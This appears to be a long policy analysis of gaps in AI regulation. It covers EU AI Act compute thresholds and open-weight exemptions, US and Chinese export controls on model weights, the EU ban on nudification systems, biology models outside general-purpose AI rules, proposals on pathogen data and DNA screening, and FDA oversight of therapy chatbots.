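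Kumar and Manning's median estimates imply that raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would exclude about 53 of the 77 covered models expected by the end of 2026, and about 84 of 165 two years later. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, would have been excluded. Developers would also have no reason to distil a 5 × 10^25 model down to 5 × 10^24 to avoid the duties, since the duties would no longer apply to the original.

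Kumar and Manning examine an alternative threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every new model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a load that a small office could plan for. The drawback is that a new model could fall outside the threshold only because a rival had trained a much larger one, which would not make the new model safer if the danger lies in what it can do.

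As of September 2026, the Commission had left the threshold at 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

As far as the public record shows, the Commission has also not used its power to designate a model below the compute threshold. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually become visible. The power is the Act's main protection against every technique that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how its developer counted training compute. To use it, the AI Office would have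 to find capable models whose developers have no duty to report that they are close to the threshold, and it already has more models above the threshold than people to evaluate them.

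## Exemptions for models with open weights

Several AI rules place fewer requirements on developers who publish their models' weights. Legislators reason that a model anyone can inspect needs less paperwork, or that nobody can control the export of a model anyone can download. The boundary between closed and open models is unusual because a company has to give its model away to cross it, and cannot take the model back. Under the AI Act, an open model loses its exemption if it is found to pose systemic risk.

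### Three lines between open and closed

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts the provider of a general-purpose model from writing technical documentation for regulators and guidance for companies that build on the model, if the model is "released under a free and open-source licence". The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because people can learn little about either from published weights. A provider whose open model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally has all the duties.

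The Act's recitals give two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information is already highly transparent. The second reason explains why the exemption covers little beyond documentation requirements.

The American rule drew a much sharper line. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Officials would have presumed refusal unless the recipient was in the United States or one of 18 partner countries. An American company with a closed model above the threshold would therefore have needed a licence, which it probably would not have got, to send the weights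 to a Polish company, but it could have posted the same weights on a public website without one.

The bureau defended the control on closed weights by pointing out that a terrorist group that obtained them once could have the model's full abilities permanently. That argument applies at least as strongly to weights that anyone can download. The bureau answered that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As far as it knew, then, the excluded category was empty when it drew the line. It also argued that with open weights, small research groups could study safety, small firms could build products such as translation applications, and governments could examine the risks for themselves. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

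Two further provisions would have moved the boundary between controlled and exempt models. The bureau exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Whenever anyone in any country published a better open model, additional closed models would have become exportable without a licence. A developer could also take a published model, train it with up to 2 × 10^25 further operations, and export the result without a licence, even if it kept the new weights private.

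None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, and the bureau said it would not enforce it. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the framework would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The administration objected that the rules would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations.

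On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft catalogue that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the lists of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The banned items include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

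The Chinese exemption looks narrower than the American one because the bureau exempted the act of publishing, while the Chinese draft exempts what is already public. A developer about to publish restricted technology for the first time would apparently still need a licence, though an easier one. The draft is not final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared.

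Both export rules also exempt customers abroad who use a model through an online service. The rules do control a company that sends private weights to another country, but a developer can avoid the licence by publishing the weights, or by keeping them at home and selling access.

### Open-washing

A developer might also claim the European exemption for a restrictive or incomplete release that it presents as open source, a practice critics call "open-washing". Yew and colleagues argue that the Act encourages this by never defining a free and open-source licence. Besides withholding documentation, a firm might put the model behind sign-up forms or leave out the safety filters that a European business would need. In their view, this breaks a bargain, since the exemption is meant to reward a contribution that others can use.

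A month after their paper appeared, the European Commission supplied much of the missing definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence does not qualify if it limits people to research or non-commercial use, forbids them to pass the model on, or requires large companies to obtain a separate licence. A model also does not qualify if its provider offers it only through its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. A provider may still check who its users are, and may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. The guidelines are not binding, but a firm that does not follow them would have to persuade the Commission that its own reading of the Act is better.

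Meta's Llama models are the best-known ones to fail this standard. Meta calls them open source, but its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. That requirement is nearly identical to one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The largest Llama models would be ineligible anyway because they were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

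The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applied a stricter test in 2024. Its definition of open-source AI also requires the developer to release the training code and detailed information about the training data. Among the models it checked, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

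The two tests give different results for most of the failures. Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok-1 all came with standard licences that allow commercial use, so they would probably meet the Commission's licence conditions even though outsiders could not reconstruct how they were trained. Whether these releases count as open-washing depends on what openness is for. A company that wants to build a product needs the weights and a permissive licence, while a researcher looking for the source of a bias needs the data. The Act relies on the compulsory training-data summary to meet part of the researcher's need.

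The guidelines also leave a gap that companies can use without any pretence. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer openly releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company trains it further with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result as a closed product. The developer is exempt from the documentation duties, and the company does not become the provider because it used only a quarter of the original compute. Nobody then has to write the model's technical documentation, even though the product is closed. The company would still have to meet the duties for high-risk systems if it used the model in one.

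### Commercial and legal reasons to publish

The framework cannot have caused open releases, because it never applied. Even if it had, it would have given developers only a modest reason to publish their weights. A company needed no licence to sell access to its model through an online service, and publishing the weights would have let competitors sell the same service.

The European exemption spares a developer some paperwork if it gives up the right to charge for the model. Developers whose models pose systemic risk have the heaviest duties and cannot use it, so it matters mainly to providers of mid-sized models. Few of those would give up a paid product to avoid writing documentation, but the exemption could still lead a developer that was already inclined to publish its weights to do so.

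Yew and colleagues list stronger motives that have nothing to do with the law. Publishing research attracts talented staff. Outsiders who build on a company's architecture improve it without pay, and the company can put their improvements into its own products. A large firm can also give away what its rivals sell to keep AI from threatening its main business. Meta and many others were publishing weights for reasons like these before the Act took effect, so the growth of open models does not by itself show that the exemption encouraged companies to release them.

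The timing of releases is also poor evidence of whether the exemption leads developers to publish their weights. OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019 on 5 August 2025, three days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. But the company kept selling closed models that carried those duties, so the new releases did not take it outside the Act. The Hugging Face study cannot settle the question either, because developers who rely on the exemption need not mention it.

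There is clearer evidence that European law made some releases less open. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for a similar decision. It responded to legal uncertainty by excluding these users instead of making its licence free enough to qualify for the exemption.

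In China, the exemption is too new to have attracted many releases, and the most prominent model launched since the draft is closed. Alibaba introduced Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, and claimed that it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The launch does not show that the draft turned Alibaba against openness, because the company had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones. That pattern suggests a commercial policy of selling the best model and giving away the rest. Alibaba also had no legal reason to publish the weights, since customers abroad can use a closed Chinese model through an online service without bringing it under the draft controls.

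A final Chinese rule would put the most pressure on developers whose foreign customers want to run a model on their own servers. These developers would need a licence to send restricted technology privately, but could release it openly under an easier procedure. If companies that used to supply these customers privately began publishing their models instead soon after the rule took effect, that would be much better evidence of a legal motive than the number of open models.

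### Harm in the open category

The clearest record of harm concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, examined one dark-web forum for *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and confirmed that 2,978 broke British law. The charity pointed to openly available image software, which offenders can legally download and run offline, where no company can detect the use.

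In the first half of 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with two in the same months of 2024. These figures depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and they do not include which model made each video. They establish that the harm is growing but not how much of it comes from open models.

Hosted services can cause the same kind of harm on a very large scale. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. This estimate is not comparable with the charity's figure, because it includes images of adults and many images that would not be criminal. It does show that keeping weights private does not prevent abuse if the company running the service allows it. However, a company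 can change a hosted service for every user at once, while nobody can recall a downloaded model.

The European exemption is not to blame for the open models' share of this harm. Developers had published powerful image generators before the Act existed, and the exemption lifts only duties to write documents. Even perfect documentation would not have stopped an offender working offline. This is much closer to neglect than to avoidance, because the Act's drafters had focused on other matters. *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a notice on a Portuguese government site, describes a Commission report that identified these systems as a potential gap because the Act's list of prohibited practices did not cover them.

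### The ban on "nudification"

The EU closed this gap with a ban on the use, which applies to AI systems rather than to models or their weights. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide from the open-source software organisation Linux Foundation Europe, the Act does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, or carry the transparency duties in Article 50. Adding a practice to Article 5 therefore makes the Act apply to open systems that engage in it.

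The amendment did this for two practices from 2 December 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. One ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Systems already on the market are not exempt, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

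Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider may not supply a system whose intended purpose is making such material. It also may not supply a system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Neither test depends on whether the weights are public.

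Open release still affects what the law can reasonably require of a provider afterwards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the legislature's reasons, includes a passage on correcting misuse under which authorities should consider a provider's method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". A company that runs its own service can monitor it and block abusers, but a developer cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded.

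AlgorithmWatch, a German human-rights organisation, had supported the ban but feared that it would make open-source developers responsible for everything other people did with their work. Its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), proposed that whoever removes a model's safeguards should be liable, not the developer who built them in. The words "significant technical modification" partly achieve this. They also leave courts with a difficult question, because access to the weights makes safeguards easier to remove. If a user can remove them with little effort, the original provider may still be liable for not having done enough.

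The ban covers systems, so a person who uploads bare weights without software to run them may argue that they have supplied only a model. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, which describes many of those who run image models at home. Prosecutors have to deal with them under criminal law, an option the recitals expressly leave open. The ban is better suited to stopping businesses that turn open models into easy-to-use products than to stopping determined individuals.

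### Measuring the extra risk of an open release

Defenders of open release accept that people misuse open models, but object to counting all of that misuse against openness. They argue that the right measure is the extra risk, meaning what attackers can do with a new model that they could not already do with existing models, search engines or textbooks. On this view, if a release adds nothing for attackers but helps thousands of researchers and small companies, a rule against it would take away that help without making anyone safer.

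The Bureau of Industry and Security's framework exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Comparing a new model with those already available is sound for any single release, but it becomes less reassuring when developers repeat it. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each passes the test, and after ten releases the public has a far more dangerous model that no single decision allowed. Comparing new releases with the models available on a fixed date would avoid this, but it would soon forbid models no more dangerous than those already in circulation.

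It also matters who switches. When a hosted service refuses dangerous requests, most users have no reason to leave but attackers do, so even if few users move to open models, much of the harm can move with them.

Some developers reduce the extra risk without any rule that singles out open models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent as a result. This precaution suits open weights because a user who removes the model's refusals would still have to teach it the missing knowledge.

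But Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 per cent. Without the precaution, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher, and the precaution reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, although the extra risk also depends on what other open models could already do. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that an open licence would not exempt Moonshot from the European duties that apply if the model poses systemic risk.

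## Specialised biology models outside rules for general-purpose AI

A specialised biology model learns from protein or genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain. ProGen generates new chains for proteins with a chosen function, and Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, works with genetic sequences up to the length of whole genomes. Researchers use such models to look for drugs, enzymes and vaccines, but someone might also use one to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. The main AI laws were written with chatbots in mind and mostly leave these models out.

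### Why biology models use so little compute

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey from 2026, reports training runs of 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP among the few models with a compute estimate. The largest runs used about a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier language models. Universities build most biology models and have less money for chips than the big AI companies, but Epoch AI thinks data holds the field back more than compute does. Biologists have billions of protein sequences, but learning a protein's exact shape, or what it does in a cell, usually requires an experiment. The main public collection of measured structures grew by only 6.5 per cent between 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an analysis from early 2024.

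Some think compute matters more than this. Latent Space's *ESM*, a 2026 interview with Alex Rives, who led the work on the ESM family of protein models, presents the models as getting predictably better at capturing protein structure and function with more compute. If that holds, developers have a reason to train much larger models.

### How the definitions leave them out

California's frontier law applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences that produces only protein sequences does not qualify, however much compute its developer used. It would also fall far below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The same is true under New York's law. Both laws are partly about AI that helps people make biological weapons, but they place duties only on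 developers of general models.

The EU's definition is less clear. Article 3(63) of the AI Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *EU AI Act Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers* gives chess and speech transcription as examples of tasks too narrow to make a model general-purpose, even one trained with 10^24 FLOP. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a harder case. It can predict protein structures, fill in missing parts of a protein and propose new proteins, which could be counted as several tasks or as one.

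*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act could cover ESM3. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict hidden parts of the data. ESM3's larger versions fit that description. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because their indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP applies to models that generate language, images or video. The paper concludes that the Act is ambiguous about biology models. Quinn Emanuel expects companies to litigate the general question of which models qualify.

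Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* explains that a model has to be general-purpose before it can count as posing systemic risk. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold as posing such risk, but it therefore cannot designate a model that is not general-purpose, even if the model is plainly dangerous.

Even if "general-purpose" were read broadly, the Act's exemption for scientific research would still exclude much of the field. Tech Policy Press considers the largest version of ESM3 ineligible for the exemption because it is commercial, but many university models could probably qualify.

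### The 10^23 line in Executive Order 14110

One rule, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), set a separate threshold for biology models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have left out nearly every biology model. But a later clause set interim reporting thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model weights and their safety test results.

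The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, but few developers had exceeded it. In early 2024 Epoch AI identified one protein model above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B. Tsinghua University and the company BioMap had trained it with about 6 × 10^23 operations in China, where a US reporting duty was unlikely to apply. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, so it served mostly as an early warning.

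The lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a gap. Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and trained partly on protein databases, but it probably fell outside the threshold because most of its training data was text. A larger model could train on far more biological data and still fall outside it. Epoch AI estimated that about seven billion protein sequences were publicly available, and that a 10^25 FLOP model typically trains on some ten trillion tokens (the small units into which a model divides its data). If the average protein has perhaps 250 amino acids, and each is one token, all of those sequences would make up less than a fifth of that model's training data. A developer could therefore take a biology model out of the covered category by adding enough text to its training data, without removing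 any biological data.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It contained only the 10^26 threshold, and the department said it would deal with biology models in "a separate survey". The proposal defined a company broadly enough to include universities and research centres, which would have mattered for biology. It was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

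### What the government watches now

No federal reporting duty has replaced the biological threshold. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer frontier models for review by federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that classified benchmarks will determine which models the order covers. A test built around cybersecurity is unlikely to identify a protein model.

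The next month, the U.S. government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs "novel forms of biological agents", unless a foreign entity on a government list of concern is involved. It does apply if a research proposal includes plans to create such an agent in the laboratory.

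The policy puts the category boundary between designing something and making it. There is a good argument for that, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and most computational biology is harmless. But one group can design a sequence and easily send the file to another group to make. The policy binds only institutions that take federal money for the life sciences, and encourages the rest to follow it.

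The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, including purely computational research. Nextgov/FCW's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with the prohibition on funding. Monitoring would at least reduce the neglect of biology models, if the group can find out what they do.

### How many models there are, and how few have safeguards

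In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov counted more than 360 biology models and found that fewer than 3 per cent had any safeguards. For its much larger 2026 survey, Epoch AI searched academic databases, used language models to sift about 34,000 candidate papers, and identified 1,196 models released since September 2024. Staff checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard, such as a filter on harmful outputs, limits on who can use the model, or removal of dangerous sequences from its training data.

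Only 3.2 per cent of the surveyed models had safeguards, and the rate was lower still among specialised models. The survey includes frontier language models, 95 per cent of which had safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the specialised models, or about 17 out of nearly 1,200. Developers had published a risk assessment before release for only 2.5 per cent of all the models, and most of these were frontier language models.

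The 1.4 per cent is hard to interpret because protein engineering and the design of small molecules, mostly for medicine, make up almost half the database, and many of these tools may need no safeguard. It would be more useful to know what share of models with dangerous abilities have safeguards, but nobody can calculate that without first testing the models. The survey also covers only what developers documented, and has little information about models inside drug companies.

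A safeguard may not last either, because about 23 per cent of the models have open weights and anyone who downloads one can train it further on the data its developer left out. Roughly one in five models in the database is a further-trained version of an existing model, and 58 of them build on one family, ESM-2.

### Neglect rather than avoidance

Companies did not build protein models to escape rules on chatbots, because a protein model cannot replace a chatbot at tasks such as drafting a letter or debugging a program. Epoch AI first estimated that the compute behind biology models had grown eight to ten times a year over six years. A later analysis with more models found that growth had slowed. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest protein language models grew about 3.7 times a year from about May 2021 (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.0), and that compute for more specialised models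 such as AlphaFold grew about 2.2 times a year from about May 2022 (1.1 to 7.4). Both estimated slowdowns began before the executive order of October 2023, so the order probably caused neither the earlier growth nor the slowdown.

If training compute grew 3.7-fold a year, a developer starting from 10^24 FLOP would take about three and a half years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Even then, the state laws would not cover the model unless it were also general-purpose.

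Neglect better explains the difference in safeguards. Lawmakers, journalists and safety researchers concentrated on chatbots, and chatbot companies responded. Much of that response came before any law required it, so the gap between 95 and 1.4 per cent does not measure what the rules achieved. Some biology developers also acted without a rule. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data. But a university group that publishes a model may have no safety staff, no legal duty and no reviewer who asks about misuse.

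### What the models add to biological risk

The executive order also commissioned a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), was published after the order was revoked. It concluded that existing tools could help design individual molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data did not exist. Six months later, Samuel King and colleagues reported that they had used genome language models to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Their result qualifies the Academies' conclusion, although these viruses do not infect people and are far simpler than those that cause pandemics.

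*We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a catalogue can list a model's size and safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do. Its authors found little published work that measures this, and they suspect there is not much classified work either.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which ESM3 and Evo 2 did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks when their developers had excluded viral data from training. Some members of the team then trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had withheld, and it improved. These experiments measure prediction on a computer, not the ability to cause harm, but they suggest that dangerous abilities depend heavily on particular data and that a developer who publishes a model's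 weights cannot keep those abilities out for good.

### Chatbots, design tools and agents

Many people who worry about biological weapons think general models deserve more attention than specialised ones. A design tool is of little use to someone who cannot work in a laboratory, while a chatbot might teach a beginner what only specialists used to know, and there are far more beginners. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* reports that several leading companies have judged that, without safeguards, their models might help a novice make a biological weapon. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, finds that frontier models have outperformed human experts on its biology benchmarks.

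A model's high test score does not show that it can help someone develop a bioweapon. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI reviewed the companies' published evaluations and found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, though it considered the risk plausible enough to justify precautions.

The case for regulating specialised biology models rests on how severe the harm could be. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, whereas a chatbot mainly lowers the skill an attacker needs. On present evidence, it seems reasonable that lawmakers started with general models. It is harder to justify making no one responsible for checking whether specialised models are becoming as dangerous, because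 a rule that applies only once a danger has been demonstrated depends on someone looking for it.

The two concerns are hard to separate when a general model acts as an agent, writing and running programs to complete a task. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now operate biological design tools for a researcher who gives only high-level directions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) accordingly treats general models, biology models, agents and automated laboratories as one connected workflow.

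The legal line between general and specialised models matters less when the agent runs on a closed frontier model, because that model's developer has safety duties and can refuse a dangerous request, whichever tool the agent would have used. NTI found that such safeguards often obstruct legitimate biologists too. The line matters as much as before if someone combines an open-weight general model with an open biology tool, because neither developer can intervene. It also matters for experts, who can run the tool themselves.

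A rule also cannot simply extend chatbot makers' methods to biology models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that alignment techniques for general models transfer poorly to biological ones. A chatbot can learn to refuse a request that states a harmful purpose, but a protein model receives a sequence and returns a sequence, so it has no stated purpose on which to base a refusal.

### Managed access to pathogen data

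The simplest remedy would be to restore the 10^23 compute threshold. A government would then know who was training the largest models, but data seems to matter more than compute in this field. The threshold would also miss a small model that someone had trained further on dangerous data.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data instead. They sort biological data into five levels, the lowest of which covers the vast majority and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data from which a model could learn how changes to a virus make it more dangerous to people than its natural form. Access rules tighten with each level, from logging who downloads the data to letting approved researchers use it only inside secure computing environments. An independent board would write the classifications, and researchers could appeal. During a serious outbreak, restrictions on data about the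 pathogen involved would be lifted.

The proposal avoids two of the boundaries that have caused trouble, because its rules would apply to all scientists, with or without federal money, and regardless of whether a model was general-purpose. The rules could also make open release less worrying, since anyone trying to restore a missing ability would struggle to get the data.

But the proposal has its own category boundary, because it would govern only newly created data and everything already public would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their levels rest on the untested assumption that a model needs detailed experimental data to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. The LessWrong post suggests that a model might also recover some of the same ability from data on distant organisms, because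 living things share ancestry. If it can, restricting viral data would burden virologists without achieving much.

Secure computing environments are expensive, especially ones large enough to train AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for them. They also say other countries with major laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders easily and research could move to wherever access was unrestricted.

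### Screening DNA orders

Screening applies later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence against known dangerous ones. This works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook, so nobody has to decide which kinds of AI model the screening covers.

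Executive Order 14110 told agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that screen. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 renewed this condition, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 supported it and proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. The condition still applies only to buyers with federal grants. Privately funded customers can choose a supplier that does not screen, which may charge less because it skips the checks. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, Nextgov/FCW reported.

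A universal duty would close that gap within the United States but not the technical one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that people could use biological design tools to produce harmful sequences that do not match a prohibited one. Screeners would then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, probably with the help of the same kind of model. This would cause delays and false alarms for legitimate customers, and suppliers abroad could still sell to anyone their own governments allowed.

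## Chatbots that give therapy without being medical devices

In the United States, software sold to treat depression is a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A general-purpose chatbot that talks with depressed people every night needs none, as long as its maker does not offer it as a treatment. The law can therefore treat two identical conversations differently because of what each maker intends its product for, whereas biology models fall outside the AI laws because of their training data and tasks.

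### How intended use makes software a device

Federal law defines a device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other things. In 2016 Congress excluded software from that definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Regulators determine what a product is for from the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for its labelling. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for its outside advisers, a company's statements, product design and distribution can all show this intent.

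The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that replaced a 2019 version in January, sorts products largely by what companies claim about them. An app may claim to promote relaxation or manage stress. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may also claim that this "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. If an app claims to help treat an anxiety disorder, it falls outside the wellness policy and the FDA can regulate it as a device. A company can therefore relabel an app by changing a claim on its website.

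The guidance also requires a wellness product to be low-risk. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA could argue that an open-ended conversation with a suicidal person fails the last test, but the guidance's examples of risky products are things like sunlamps, lasers and implants. The FDA also does not enforce device requirements against some software that does count as a device, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day", because it considers the risk low.

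A developer can hide a chatbot's purpose more easily in its advertising than in its design. If a developer trained a general chatbot to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured treatment that teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts), the FDA might infer an intent to treat, whatever the advertisements said. The FDA does not appear to have made this argument against any general chatbot. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview.

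### What the FDA has decided so far

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI, which were typically available on prescription. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market, most of them sold as wellness products that the FDA had never reviewed.

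According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair said at the start of the meeting that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Members instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that they thought it could bring earlier treatment to more people, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing it, and a plan for worsening symptoms. They were more comfortable with using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

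The FDA then asked its expert panel to imagine the chatbot being sold without a prescription, diagnosing depression on its own, and finally treating several conditions in people who had felt sad but never seen a clinician. In *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, Craven (2025) reports that members seemed shocked and at times speechless. But the last scenario is close to how people already use general chatbots, which the meeting had left out of its discussion.

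In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. Industry wants that category kept narrow, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked that "device" not cover software outside the statutory definition. According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Its separate guidance on the evidence that mental health devices need was still unfinished in September.

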